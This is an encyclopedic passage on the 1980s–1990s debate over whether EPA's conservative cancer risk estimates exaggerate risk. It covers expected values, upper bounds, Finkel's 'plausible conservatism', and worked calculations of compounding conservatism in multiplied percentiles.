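Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote that conservative estimates might increase the total risk to the public, though they called this an open question. It depends partly on whether money is limited. Suppose an agency can choose between two programmes that each cost $10 million. One would prevent 20 cancers, which assessors report as 40, and the other would prevent 10, which they report as 100. If the agency has only $10 million, it picks the second programme, and ten more people get cancer than if it had picked the first. If it has $20 million, it runs both, and ranking them wrongly makes no difference. Exaggeration may then waste money on programmes that are not worth their cost, but it does not leave anyone less protected.

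Chris Whipple examined the same problem in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986). Whipple argued that conservatism generally protects people only when overlooking a real hazard does far more harm than a false alarm, controlling one hazard doesn't take significant resources from others, and removing a hazard doesn't create a significant new one.

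Whipple's chapter gives arguments for and against the view that resources for regulation are limited. Companies pay most of the cost of regulation, so an agency's budget does not directly limit that spending, and Congress has never set an overall ceiling on it. But agencies have limited staff and scientific expertise, and political resistance from companies may restrict how much an agency can make them spend.

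Even with unlimited money, people may replace one risk with another. The US ban on the sweetener cyclamate led to greater use of saccharin, and Whipple thought this might have replaced a small risk with a larger one, although both risks were very uncertain. An electric utility that gives up nuclear power may burn coal instead. Whipple thought comparing carcinogens could still be reasonable if assessors used the same conservative assumptions for each. Risk assessments of coal and nuclear power share no such assumptions, so Whipple recommended comparing their mean risks.

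### Value judgements inside the science

Nichols and Zeckhauser reported that assessors usually gave EPA's administrator and other political appointees only the upper bound on a risk, and rarely the range of plausible risks or the most likely one. Many officials knew that this number was high, but far fewer realised how many separate assumptions had raised it or how large the combined effect could be.

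This objection holds however large the exaggeration is. An official may have good reason to want a tenfold margin of safety, but if assessors have already added one without saying so, the official can neither debate it nor answer to the public for it. Officials who suspect every estimate is too high may also start discounting them all by guesswork. Nichols and Zeckhauser feared that officials would then rely more on what industry could afford and on short-term political pressure. Whipple likewise thought regulators who tried to compensate for conservatism would become less predictable and more arbitrary.

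Many critics wanted assessors to report a range of estimates. Nichols and Zeckhauser agreed, but thought a range was not enough. An official told only that a risk is between zero and 1 in 10,000 still has to decide which figure to believe, which is a scientific judgement. The existing system had the opposite problem, because scientists were making decisions about values.

### Expected value as the remedy

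Their solution was for scientists to say how likely each estimate was to be right, and for officials to base most decisions on the expected value. Suppose one set of assumptions gives a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and another gives 1 in 10,000, which is 10 in 100,000. Scientists think the lower estimate has a 90 percent chance of being right and the higher one a 10 percent chance. The expected risk, in cases per 100,000 people, is:

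0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

An agency that follows the conservative rule would use 10, about five times the expected value. An agency that chooses the most likely figure would use 1, about half the expected value, and would ignore a real possibility that the danger is ten times as great.

Nichols and Zeckhauser listed several advantages. Estimates would differ because scientists thought the risks differed, not because some estimates were more exaggerated than others. Scientists would judge the probabilities, and officials would decide how much protection to require. Officials would also have less reason to discount what scientists told them.

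Using expected values does not mean waiting for proof that a chemical is dangerous. Whipple described a 1978 argument by Talbot Page, who proposed weighing the cost of missing a real hazard against the cost of a false alarm. If a chemical has a probability *p* of being dangerous, regulating it makes sense when:

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should regulate whenever *p* is above 1 percent. Page thought that for many environmental risks, "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety might be enough to justify regulation. This rule can be very strict because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm, and the probability can remain a scientist's honest estimate.

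### Risk aversion and the fear of cancer

Some defenders of upper bounds said that people are risk-averse and want protection from the worst case. Nichols and Zeckhauser replied that this misunderstands risk aversion. Many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, even though the expected loss is only $100. They pay extra because losing the house would be so bad, and they can do so without overestimating the chance of fire.

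For one person who may or may not get cancer, there are only two outcomes, so risk aversion makes no difference. Nichols and Zeckhauser illustrated this with a choice between two chemicals:

- Chemical A causes cancer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure.
- Chemical B has a 95 percent chance of being harmless and a 5 percent chance of causing cancer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year.

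The overall probability of getting cancer from B is 5 percent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the risk from A. Someone who chooses A to be on the safe side, because B's risk could be ten times higher, doubles their chance of getting cancer.

Others argued that assessors should be especially conservative about cancer because it is a particularly bad way to die. Nichols and Zeckhauser answered that society should then give more weight to each cancer death it prevents. By their analogy, a school system that cares most about its weakest readers should put a higher value on those pupils' progress, but should not overstate how well their reading programme works. If society decides that a cancer death is twice as bad as another death, it can apply that weight equally to every carcinogen. Upper bounds instead add a different margin to the estimated risk of each chemical, with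 the largest margins for the chemicals scientists understand least.

They also doubted that cancer deserved extra weight. Car crashes often kill people at a much younger age than cancer does, and a 20-year-old who could reduce either lifetime risk by the same amount might well choose to reduce the risk of dying in a crash.

### Catastrophes

The argument about the two chemicals concerns a single person. Suppose they are pesticides and EPA must decide which one to allow, with a million people exposed either way. At the rates above, A would cause about 100 cancers a year. B would have a 5 percent chance of causing 1,000 and a 95 percent chance of causing none. (The article gives 10 and 100 cancers, which would be right for 100,000 people.) B's expected number of cases is still half of A's, at 50 a year, but some people would want society to choose A because its worst case is better.

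People usually made this argument about nuclear power, where a major accident is very unlikely but could kill many people at once. Some held that the loss from an accident rises with the square of the number killed. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then be as bad as a million separate deaths.

Applying the square rule to the pesticides would reverse the choice. A's loss would be 100², or 10,000, while B's expected loss would be 5 percent of 1,000², or 50,000. So a strong enough aversion to catastrophe can justify choosing the option with more expected deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser were "extremely skeptical" that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. They added that even if they are, that would not justify inflating the risk estimate. The square rule already makes B five times as bad as A. An assessor who also treated B's worst case as certain would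 count the same concern twice and make B 100 times as bad.

They regarded the issue as largely irrelevant to most environmental carcinogens in any case, because these cause relatively few cancers, scattered too widely to distinguish from ordinary variation. Using the standard conservative assumptions, a recent EPA study had estimated that several dozen toxic air pollutants together caused fewer than 2,000 of the country's about 850,000 cancers a year. Many of these cases came from millions of small sources such as cars and wood stoves, so most individual regulations would affect only a handful of cases.

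Nichols and Zeckhauser's case for ignoring catastrophe aversion rests partly on the small number of deaths at stake with these pollutants, so it may not apply to other dangers. Whipple similarly argued that setting a limit for a carcinogen slightly too high is unlikely to cause a public health disaster, but that the same may not be true of errors about biotechnology or climate change.

### Where the probabilities would come from

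Expected values require probabilities, and Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that there was no objective way to find them for some steps. They named two, extrapolating from high doses to low ones and from animals to people. Until biology improved, agencies would have to ask several experts for their subjective probabilities. These two steps also include the largest factors in their list of exaggerations, so their remedy would change the estimates most at the steps where it relies most on expert opinion.

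Whipple noted that asking experts raises the question of whose estimates to accept. If one panel judges chemical A and a more pessimistic panel judges chemical B, ranking the chemicals by expected value could put them in the wrong order, just as ranking them by upper bound can.

Hugh Conway, OSHA's director of regulatory analysis, was also doubtful. In a 1987 letter that the Cato Institute has republished, he wrote that so many steps were uncertain that subjective probabilities might bring little improvement. He also pointed out that the method raises the best estimate in the two-estimate example from 1 in 100,000 to almost 2 in 100,000. Nichols and Zeckhauser replied that this was no objection, because they wanted accurate estimates rather than low ones. They agreed that assigning the probabilities would be difficult, and repeated that expected value was a long-term goal.

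In the meantime, they proposed changes that agencies could make without asking experts for probabilities. Fitting the dose-response model differently could halve the overestimation. Assessors could use realistic assumptions about how pollution spreads and where people spend their time, and consider all the animal experiments instead of only the one that gives the highest risk. They could also show officials a wider range of estimates. Even if each change only halved an estimate, three together would reduce it by a factor of eight.

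## The defence of conservative estimates, 1988 to 1994

Howard Latin, a law professor at Rutgers University, agreed with Nichols and Zeckhauser that EPA's risk assessors were making hidden value judgments. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to leave those judgments to political appointees, but Latin argued in *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988) that nobody can estimate the risk of a toxic chemical without making them, so agencies should openly make and defend them. In 1989 Adam Finkel, a fellow at the research institute Resources for the Future, published *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, a law review article disputing the claim that EPA's estimates were far too high. He returned to the subject in 1994 as a member of a National Research Council committee.

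### Policy choices inside "good science"

In its 1986 guidelines, EPA told assessors to use the "most scientifically appropriate interpretation" of the evidence. Latin thought the evidence was usually too weak for that instruction to give them much guidance. In FDA's proceedings on saccharin, the lowest and highest risk estimates differed by a factor of more than a million. With a range that wide, whoever picks the estimate in practice decides whether the government will regulate.

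Benzene was one of the best-studied carcinogens, but the evidence on it still had large gaps. EPA relied partly on Aksoy's study of Turkish workers who made shoes and handbags in unventilated shops. Aksoy reported 13 leukaemias per 100,000 workers, against a normal rate of 6. Other experts put the normal rate anywhere from 3 to 14, so the workers' rate could have been anything from slightly below normal to more than four times normal. Aksoy also had no records of each worker's exposure and estimated it from a few measurements.

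Latin pointed out that a regulator who waits for more evidence, as a scientist can, has still made a decision, because people go on breathing the chemical in the meantime.

Latin also found that EPA was cautious on some questions and took a middle position on others, without explaining why. One example is the conversion of doses from animals to people. California's health department had used tumours in male mice to estimate the human risk from benzene at 1 part per billion in three ways:

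| Doses treated as equally dangerous | Estimated cancers per million people |
|---|---|
| Equal milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day | 14 |
| Equal milligrams per unit of body surface per day | 170 |
| Equal milligrams per kilogram of body weight over a lifetime | 580 |

The last estimate is the highest because people live about 35 times as long as mice, so they take in far more in total at the same daily dose. Nichols and Zeckhauser had counted EPA's use of surface area as a 13-fold exaggeration for mice, but they compared it only with the first method. The department said that nobody had studied which method was best.

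Latin also complained about cost and delay. In the late 1970s, agencies had refused to reargue in every case whether carcinogens have a safe threshold. Under the 1986 guidelines, companies could raise such questions for each chemical, and EPA's scientists had to examine whatever the companies submitted.

Two other law professors, Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart, had suggested that agencies might one day rank all their risks and spend money where it would reduce risk the most. Latin called the idea "not merely 'fanciful' but fantastic", because an agency cannot trade one risk against another unless it knows their relative sizes with reasonable confidence. The same objection applies to Nichols and Zeckhauser, who wanted better rankings. But Latin accepted that agencies still have to set priorities somehow. He did not think they should always assume the worst, and suggested that they consider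 what Congress cared about most, how long an assessment would take, whether a mistake could be catastrophic, and whether research was likely to settle the question soon.

### Two kinds of error

The National Research Council committee reviewed EPA's methods for toxic air pollutants in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994). Its members disagreed about how cautious EPA should be and published two opposing essays as appendices. Finkel wrote *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* for the members who wanted EPA to keep favouring high estimates. Roger McClellan and Warner North replied in *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*.

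Finkel thought that Congress and the public would clearly rather an agency overestimate a risk and spend too much money on it than underestimate it and let too many people die. An industry coalition had compared EPA's estimates to an inflated forecast of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport, and Finkel used the same example to defend the estimates. A traveller who may find either no queue at the ticket desk or a 20-minute one will allow more than ten minutes, because missing the plane is much worse than waiting for it.

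If each minute late is *c* times as bad as each minute early, the traveller should allow enough time to have a *c*/(*c* + 1) chance of arriving before the plane leaves. That is the median travel time if lateness and earliness are equally bad, and the 95th percentile if lateness is 19 times as bad.

McClellan and North replied that most travellers would rather hear the possibilities than a single cautious number. An adviser could tell them that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20 percent chance that traffic adds 10 to 30 minutes and a less than 5 percent chance that the trip takes more than an hour. The formula supports this argument, because two travellers with different values of *c* should leave at different times, and neither can work out when if the adviser says only "allow an hour".

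Finkel answered that officials cannot choose a margin of safety until someone has estimated how bad the risk might be. If officials had only central estimates and multiplied each by the same safety factor, they would protect people too much from some chemicals and too little from others. This is a good reason to show officials the upper bound, but not a reason to leave out the rest of the range. Also, unlike the traveller, who has only one plane to catch, an agency that spends extra effort on one chemical may have less for the next.

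### Margins of safety in the law

Finkel also appealed to the Clean Air Act, which covers pollutants that "may reasonably be anticipated" to cause harm and calls for an ample margin of safety. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court held that EPA could act before it was certain of harm. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), the same court let the agency set a limit below the level it had judged safe, to allow for the weaknesses of risk assessment.

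The 1987 ruling supports a margin of safety but does not favour putting it in the risk estimate. The court described an administrator who first decides what level is safe and then sets the limit lower. If the risk estimate is already high, this adds a second margin. Finkel argued more generally that an agency whose job includes preventing unlikely disasters has to find out what those disasters might look like. He did not rest his case on the statutes, which Congress could change.

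### Why a best estimate is not neutral

Even an agency that wants the mean has to explore the high values first, because they contribute most of the mean in a lopsided distribution. In Finkel's simple example, scientists have two incompatible theories. The risk is zero under the first and X under the second. If the first has a probability *p* of being right, the mean is (1 − *p*)X, so the agency needs to know X to calculate it.

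Suppose X is 1 in 1,000 and *p* is 90 percent. The mean is then 1 in 10,000, which is the expected value that Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted officials to use. The whole committee opposed reporting that figure alone. Neither theory implies a risk of 1 in 10,000, and officials who see only the mean would not realise that research might show the true risk to be zero or ten times the mean. The committee could not agree on what to advise officials to do in such a case.

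Critics often asked EPA for a "best estimate". Finkel replied that any single estimate strikes some balance between overestimating and underestimating the risk. Choosing the median, for example, means counting the two errors as equally bad.

Finkel's example was EPA's use of the most sensitive animals. Researchers usually test up to four groups, male and female rats and mice, and critics wanted EPA to combine the results. Combining them makes the estimate worse if people resemble the most sensitive group, but improves it if they resemble one of the others. Finkel concluded that combining the groups is also a policy choice. He was right, but the two choices don't predict cancers equally well. If scientists have no idea which group people resemble, each group has a one in four chance of being the right match, and the expected potency is the average of the four.

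A case involving methylene chloride, a solvent once used to decaffeinate coffee, better illustrates the danger of "best estimates". EPA lowered its potency estimate by a factor of 9. In a short version of his article for Resources for the Future, Finkel cited an analysis by government scientists of the uncertainty in that potency. They found that to keep a 95th-percentile estimate, EPA might well have had to raise the old figure by a factor of 1.5. Finkel suggested in his 1994 appendix that the discrepancy may have arisen because EPA replaced cautious values in the old model with middle values in the new one. If so, anyone comparing methylene chloride with other chemicals would have mistaken EPA's less cautious estimate for evidence of lower risk.

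Finkel agreed that some cautious assumptions were gratuitous, such as worst-case exposures that reliable data could easily refute, but he thought upper confidence limits were different. He gave the example of a star baseball player who gets one hit in his first 20 attempts. The player can fairly refuse a pay cut, because he has always got a hit about one time in three. Similarly, Finkel wrote, 5 tumours in 50 rats suggest a 10 percent risk but are only weak evidence against a risk several times higher.

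This understates how much researchers can learn from 50 rats. If the true risk were 20 percent, they would see five tumours or fewer in only about 5 percent of experiments, and if it were 30 percent, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The player also has years of past results, which a new chemical lacks. Finkel's argument is much stronger at low doses, where the tumour counts provide very little information about the slope.

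### What the assessments left out

Nichols and Zeckhauser had concentrated on steps that raised the estimates. Standard assessments also had several gaps that could make them too low:

- *Differences between people.* Finkel complained that assessors treated people as if they were as alike as inbred laboratory rodents. If risk is proportional to dose, the total number of cancers depends only on average susceptibility, but the most susceptible people face a higher risk than the estimate implies.
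- *Mixtures.* Two chemicals may do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Finkel thought scientists had put much less effort into studying such combinations than into looking for reasons to lower risk estimates.
- *Early life.* Most rodent experiments start several weeks after birth and last two years. Huff, Jacobson and Davis (2008), in *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens*, proposed starting in the womb and continuing for at least 30 months or until the animals die. EPA published guidance on early-life exposure to carcinogens alongside its new guidelines in 2005.
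- *Indirect exposure.* Some solvents evaporate from hot tap water, and people breathe them in while they shower.
- *Untested chemicals.* EPA did not estimate a cancer risk for a chemical without adequate evidence, so such a chemical added nothing to any total. A negative test in rodents does not prove that a chemical is safe for people either.

Finkel expected that most factors science had not yet discovered would turn out to raise risks, though he allowed that people might prove more resistant than assessors assumed. These gaps weaken the charge that EPA's estimates are far too high overall, but not the charge that the errors are uneven, and they may make the unevenness worse. For example, leaving out exposure from showers lowers the risk estimate a lot for a solvent that evaporates easily and hardly at all for a metal, so the solvent looks safer by comparison.

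### Checks against human data

The most direct way to test the estimates is to compare potencies from animals with cancers in people. Allen, Crump and Shipp (1988), in *Correlation between carcinogenic potency of chemicals in animals and humans*, did this for 23 chemicals, all they could find with reasonably strong evidence of carcinogenicity and usable data from both people and animals. According to the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), they measured potency by the TD25, the dose that gives cancer to about a quarter of those exposed. They analysed the animal data in many ways, varying how they scaled doses to people, whether they counted benign tumours and whether they averaged results across experiments. Almost all the methods gave potencies that correlated strongly with the human ones, with coefficients as high as 0.9.

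This is good evidence that animal tests can put carcinogens in roughly the right order. It is weaker evidence of the size of the risks, because the correlation would be just as high if every animal estimate were 100 times too large. Finkel separately reported one research group's finding that estimates from conservative methods agreed fairly well, on average, with potencies observed in people. He cautioned that such comparisons were possible for only about two dozen substances, and that the human potencies might be too low because they usually came from small groups of relatively healthy workers.

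An estimate for a particular chemical can still be badly wrong. The National Research Council warned that errors in converting potencies between species can be 100-fold or more. Such errors are possible even when the correlation between species is high, because carcinogens vary so widely in potency, by a factor of nearly 10 million in one large database. If potencies were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, about 1 estimate in 20 would be wrong by a factor of more than 50 even with a correlation of 0.9.

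Allen and colleagues also did not test the straight-line extrapolation to low doses, the step that Nichols and Zeckhauser thought could exaggerate risks the most. A dose that gives cancer to a quarter of people is far above those EPA usually regulates. Finkel cited Harvard researchers who found that, for many chemicals, the curve that best fitted the data was steeper at low doses than at high ones. That is evidence against a general bias in the straight line, but it cannot show what happens at doses too low to cause a measurable number of tumours.

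Goodman and Wilson (1991), whose results the National Research Council also summarised, studied chemicals that caused cancer in rodents but for which human studies were inconclusive. For 22 of the 29 chemicals on an earlier researcher's list, they compared the excess cancers in the human studies with predictions from rodent potencies and judged the two "roughly consistent". This is a weak test, because a small human study may be consistent with both the predicted risk and no risk. It could reveal a large exaggeration only where the study was big enough to detect the predicted cancers.

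The Council also gave a reason to doubt how informative the animal potencies are. Researchers usually set the highest dose in an experiment near the most the animals can tolerate. Dividing that dose by 380,000 closely approximates the dose at which EPA's model puts the upper-bound risk at 1 in a million. So once a chemical has been found to cause tumours, an assessor can predict EPA's result fairly well without knowing how many tumours it caused. The Council still thought the potencies were meaningful as crude indicators, because tolerated doses vary enormously between chemicals.

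### The most conservative plausible model

In 1994, Finkel proposed something more limited than assuming the worst. For each gap in the science, experts would decide which models were plausible, and EPA would adopt as its default the one that tended to give the highest risk estimate. Assessors would then describe the uncertainty in the model's inputs, such as the potency slope or the amount of pollution people breathe, and officials would choose how cautious to be about them. EPA would check the results against human data and pollution measurements where it could, and would tell the public that the estimates were deliberately high.

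Under this rule, the linearized multistage model was the right default. Biology and data supported it, no other model had much better support, and it gave higher risk estimates than the other plausible models. Some scientists had suggested a curve that rises even more steeply at low doses. Finkel thought this curve might be right for certain chemicals but was not plausible for chemicals in general, so EPA should not use it as the default.

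He also proposed that EPA abandon a default only if it had persuasive evidence, reflected in a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists, that the new model was at "the conservative end of the spectrum" of plausible ones. So even if most experts thought a model that gave lower risks was more likely to be right, it could not replace the default until scientists agreed that the default was no longer plausible.

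Finkel's reasons were partly practical. The test would stop EPA from changing its estimates with every new theory. He also believed that researchers put far more effort into theories that lower risk estimates than into theories that raise them. If EPA started high, that research would bring its estimates down towards the truth, but if it started too low, few people would look for the mistake.

McClellan and North did not object to conservative defaults, and said that EPA already chose them this way. They objected to the test because scientists can rarely show that a model is implausible at doses where there are no data. A default might therefore remain in use long after a better model was available, and researchers would have little reason to develop one.

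Their example was formaldehyde. EPA's default method gave an upper-bound risk of 1.6 in 100 for people exposed to 1 part per million. Researchers then measured how much of the chemical reached the tissue where cancers might start. With data from rats the upper bound fell to 2.8 in 1,000, and with data from monkeys to 3.3 in 10,000, about a fiftieth of the original figure. At each stage the true risk might still have been zero.

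The formaldehyde measurements might have passed Finkel's test, or might not have needed to. He said EPA could readily add good new data to an existing model, whether they raised or lowered the estimate, and these measurements replaced the amount in the air with the amount that reached the tissue. The two sides disagree more sharply about a new dose-response curve, such as one with a safe threshold. If both the curve and the straight line were plausible, McClellan and North would give officials both estimates, while Finkel's rule would have EPA keep the straight line as its default.

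How much this would exaggerate a risk depends on what "plausible" means, which Finkel did not quantify. If a default needs only a 5 percent chance of being right to count as plausible, it could be up to 20 times the expected risk, but if it needs a 25 percent chance, it could be at most four times the expected risk.

### Why the committee did not agree

In 1989 Finkel conceded the main point about priorities, calling their distortion the "fundamental logical flaw" of conservatism. In his example, assessors assume round-the-clock exposure at the edge of two factory sites. They estimate a risk of 1 in 10,000 at the first, where nobody lives nearby, and 1 in 100,000 at the second, where somebody does. The first looks ten times as dangerous, though it may endanger no one.

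In 1994 Finkel suggested two remedies. EPA could try to be about equally cautious in every assessment, and it could produce central estimates "for use in ranking exercises only", perhaps by giving each rival theory a subjective probability. For ranking, this comes close to what Nichols and Zeckhauser had asked for. Finkel added that no single ranking of uncertain risks is correct, since means and upper bounds can rank them differently. But an agency that aims to prevent the most cancers on average has a reason to prefer the mean.

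He also admitted that his test would slow the adoption of less conservative models in their early stages. McClellan and North accepted upper bounds for screening and for chemicals with little data. They wanted full probability distributions for the most important decisions, but knew of no major regulation for which an agency had prepared one from the best available data on both potency and exposure.

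The committee agreed that EPA should say more clearly when it would replace a default, but disagreed on what the standard should be. McClellan and North thought the degree of caution was a policy question for EPA to settle after public comment, and feared that people would mistake a recommendation from the National Research Council for a scientific finding. Finkel replied that "full use of scientific information" was no more neutral, because assessors would have to either choose among theories using unstated values or present every possible interpretation of the evidence. The committee recommended no principle for choosing or replacing defaults.

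## Does conservatism compound? Calculations and tests, 1990 to 1994

The committee could not agree on how cautious a single assumption should be. Critics also complained that cautious assumptions multiply. *The Perils of Prudence* had illustrated this with five factors, each doubled, that together exaggerate a risk 32 times. The complaint became so familiar that Massachusetts DEP's *Conservatism & Uncertainty in Risk Assessment* (1992) listed "compounding conservativeness" among the criticisms people made of risk assessment nationwide. Over the next two years, several analysts replaced examples like the five doubled factors with general formulas and tests on real assessments, and found that the effect is real but varies greatly from case to case.

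### From the 95th percentile to the 99.99th

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, considered an assessor who sets every factor in a risk calculation at the same high percentile, such as the 95th, and multiplies them. If the factors are independent, the result lies at a higher percentile than the one chosen. How much higher depends on the number of factors, their relative uncertainties, and the percentile chosen.

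Bogen applied this to lognormal factors, which make the calculation short. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, each of which is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ. Because the factors are independent, the sum is also normally distributed and its variance is the sum of their variances, so its standard deviation is √(Σσ²).

An assessor who sets a factor at its p-th percentile moves its logarithm up from the median by z × σ, where z is 1.645 for the 95th percentile. Over all the factors, these moves add up to z × Σσ. Dividing by the standard deviation of the sum gives the percentile of the final estimate, p′:

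p′ = Φ(z × Σσ / √(Σσ²))

Φ is the function that turns a number of standard deviations into a percentile. The moves add up in full, but the standard deviation of the sum grows more slowly, because high values of some factors tend to cancel low values of others. If all the factors are equally uncertain, the formula gives these results:

| Factors set at the 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the true value is higher | Percentile for each factor that would put the product at the 95th |
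|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 1 in 20 | 95 |
| 2 | 99.0 | 1 in 100 | 88 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 1 in 460 | 83 |
| 5 | 99.99 | 1 in 8,500 | 77 |

The chance in the last row is higher than 1 in 3.2 million (5 percent to the fifth power), which is the chance that all five factors are above their 95th percentiles at once. The product can also exceed the estimate if one factor is extremely high and the others are only fairly high.

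Compounding is much weaker if one factor is far more uncertain than the rest. EPA staff illustrated this in their 2004 paper with a chemical whose concentration varies by three orders of magnitude, while factors such as breathing rate vary by 25 percent either way. Suppose there are two of these narrow factors, and 95 percent of values fall within the ranges given. Setting all three factors at the 95th percentile then puts the product at only the 97th. Using the 95th percentile for the concentration and means for the other two puts the product almost exactly at the 95th. EPA's 1992 exposure guidelines similarly recommended near-maximum values for one or more of the most influential factors and means for the others.

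### How far above the mean?

An estimate's percentile shows how likely it is to be too low, but not how much too high it is likely to be. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) therefore used both the percentile of the final estimate and the ratio of that estimate to the value at the intended percentile. When three equally uncertain lognormal factors are each set at their 95th percentile, the final estimate falls at the 99.8th percentile whatever their σ. But it is 1.7 times the true 95th percentile if each factor has a σ of 0.25, and 8 times if each has a σ of 1.

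Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted agencies to use expected values, so their argument calls for a comparison with the mean. For one lognormal factor:

95th percentile / mean = e^(1.645σ − σ²/2)

The mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, so these ratios multiply. The next table uses this formula to give the assessor's estimate as a multiple of the mean when every factor is at its 95th percentile. This calculation does not come from any of the published studies.

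| σ of each factor | One factor | Three factors | Five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 33 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 31 | 310 |
| 1.645 | 3.9 | 58 | 870 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| 3.29 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.014 | 0.0008 |

All the estimates in the last column are at the 99.99th percentile, but they range from 870 times the mean to less than a thousandth of it. For one factor, the ratio of the estimate to the mean peaks at about 3.9 and falls below 1 once σ exceeds about 3.3.

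The row for a σ of 0.5 nearly matches the 32-fold exaggeration in the 1986 example. A factor with that σ is only moderately uncertain, since its 95th percentile is about five times its 5th. The example was therefore reasonable if assessors really did set all five factors that high.

Most of this exaggeration comes from multiplying the factors' 95th percentiles together. The product of the five factors is lognormal, with a σ of 1.1, and its true 95th percentile is only 3.4 times the mean. The true 95th percentile of a lognormal risk can never be more than 3.9 times the mean, however many factors go into it. An agency that calculated it for every hazard would therefore exaggerate some risks at most 3.9 times as much as others, as long as none had a σ above 3.3. If the agency multiplied 95th percentiles instead, the exaggeration could differ between hazards by a factor of hundreds, and the agency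 could rank them in badly the wrong order.

Five medians multiplied together would err the other way, giving only a twelfth of the mean if each factor has a σ of 1.

### When the 95th percentile is below the mean

In 1989, Finkel conceded in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* that multiplying five cautious estimates gives a product with much less than a 5 percent chance of being too low. But he replied that critics were confusing how unlikely an estimate is with how large its error is. When very high values are possible, an estimate that is unlikely to be too low may still be reasonable.

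He went further in his 1994 appendix for the National Academies. If the 95th percentile of each factor is below its mean, he wrote, every extra factor makes the final estimate less conservative relative to the mean. The last row of the table confirms this.

Finkel's numbers are also right for lognormal distributions. If the standard error is a factor of 10 in either direction, σ is 2.3, the mean is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times the median. If the standard error is a factor of 25, the mean is 178 times the median and the 95th percentile is 199 times the median, so the two are nearly equal.

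The first case is weaker evidence about EPA's practice than it seems, because it uses the 90th percentile rather than the 95th. The 95th percentile is 44 times the median, or about three times the mean. An assessor who multiplied five such factors, each at its 95th percentile, would still overstate the expected risk by a factor of almost 300.

The 95th percentile falls below the mean only when a factor is so uncertain that its 95th percentile is more than 50,000 times its 5th. Few measurable quantities are that uncertain. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) gave the example of factory emissions that analysts estimate from standard rates without testing the factory. It put the uncertainty at a factor of about 100 and suggested a distribution with a σ of 2.3, which is too small for the 95th percentile to fall below the mean.

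The choice of cancer model can matter even more, but if there are two possible models, the higher estimate can't be below the weighted average of the two. Finkel's argument works only if the distribution has a long tail above the number the assessor chose, but EPA's staff and advisers generally thought the true risk was unlikely to be above the straight-line estimate. His mathematics is correct, but it probably applies to few of the factors that EPA multiplied.

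His example of indoor radon, a radioactive gas, shows the difference between defending the mean and the 95th percentile. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, the average level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about 20 percent of homes exceeded it. If the levels were lognormal, the median was about 2.4 and the 95th percentile about 39. Using the median would therefore badly underestimate total exposure, but using the 95th percentile would overstate the mean by a factor of 3.9, almost exactly the maximum for a single lognormal factor.

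The Council's committee looked for a summary that would be cautious by both standards. It suggested that EPA might report the average of the highest 5 percent of possible risks, which is always above both the 95th percentile and the mean. For a lognormal risk with a σ of 2, this average would be 13 times the mean, while the 95th percentile would be 3.6 times the mean. The average can never exceed 20 times the mean, because the top 5 percent of values can't contribute more than the whole mean.

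### Superfund and EPA's own target

A year before Bogen and Cullen, Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, compared EPA's instructions for hazardous waste sites with the agency's goals. EPA had set its usual range of tolerated cancer risk and had also decided that no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people who might be exposed should face a risk above the goal for a site.

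Burmaster and Harris, who worked for the companies Alceon and Environ, argued that EPA had settled on an acceptable risk and then required cleanups that protected people far more than that risk level called for. They blamed EPA's guidance, which had assessors combine cautious exposure values in a way that went beyond the "reasonable maximum exposure" the agency had defined.

This criticism does not depend on preferring expected values. Someone who thinks EPA should protect 95 percent of people can still object to a method that protects 99.8 percent without anyone having decided to do so. By Bogen's formula, this happens when assessors set three equally variable exposure factors at their 95th percentiles. To protect 90 to 95 percent, they would have to set each factor between its 77th and 83rd percentiles.

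EPA's staff defended the method in 2004. Assessors use an upper limit on the average concentration and choose high values for only some of the other factors. The staff said the result is reasonably conservative because concentrations usually vary the most. Their example supports this: if the assessor uses the mean concentration and sets the two factors that vary less at their 95th percentiles, the estimate is at the 86th percentile, slightly below EPA's target.

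But this treats differences between places as differences between people. The staff explained that using the average concentration assumes a person is equally likely to be anywhere in the contaminated area. People who move around like that for years all encounter roughly the average concentration. Their exposures then differ mainly because of the other factors, which assessors set high, and an estimate based on two 95th percentiles is at the 99th percentile of those exposures.

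In this example the estimate is still only 1.4 times the mean, because the two factors vary so little. The exaggeration at real sites could be much greater. In *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments*, Viscusi and colleagues (1997) examined 141 Superfund sites and found that EPA's cautious inputs gave estimates 27 times those from mean inputs.

The staff concluded that combining default assumptions "does not result in exaggerated estimates". But they also wrote that nobody can tell where in the plausible range an estimate lies without a detailed uncertainty analysis. If so, they could not rule out exaggeration at sites without such an analysis.

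### Tests on published assessments

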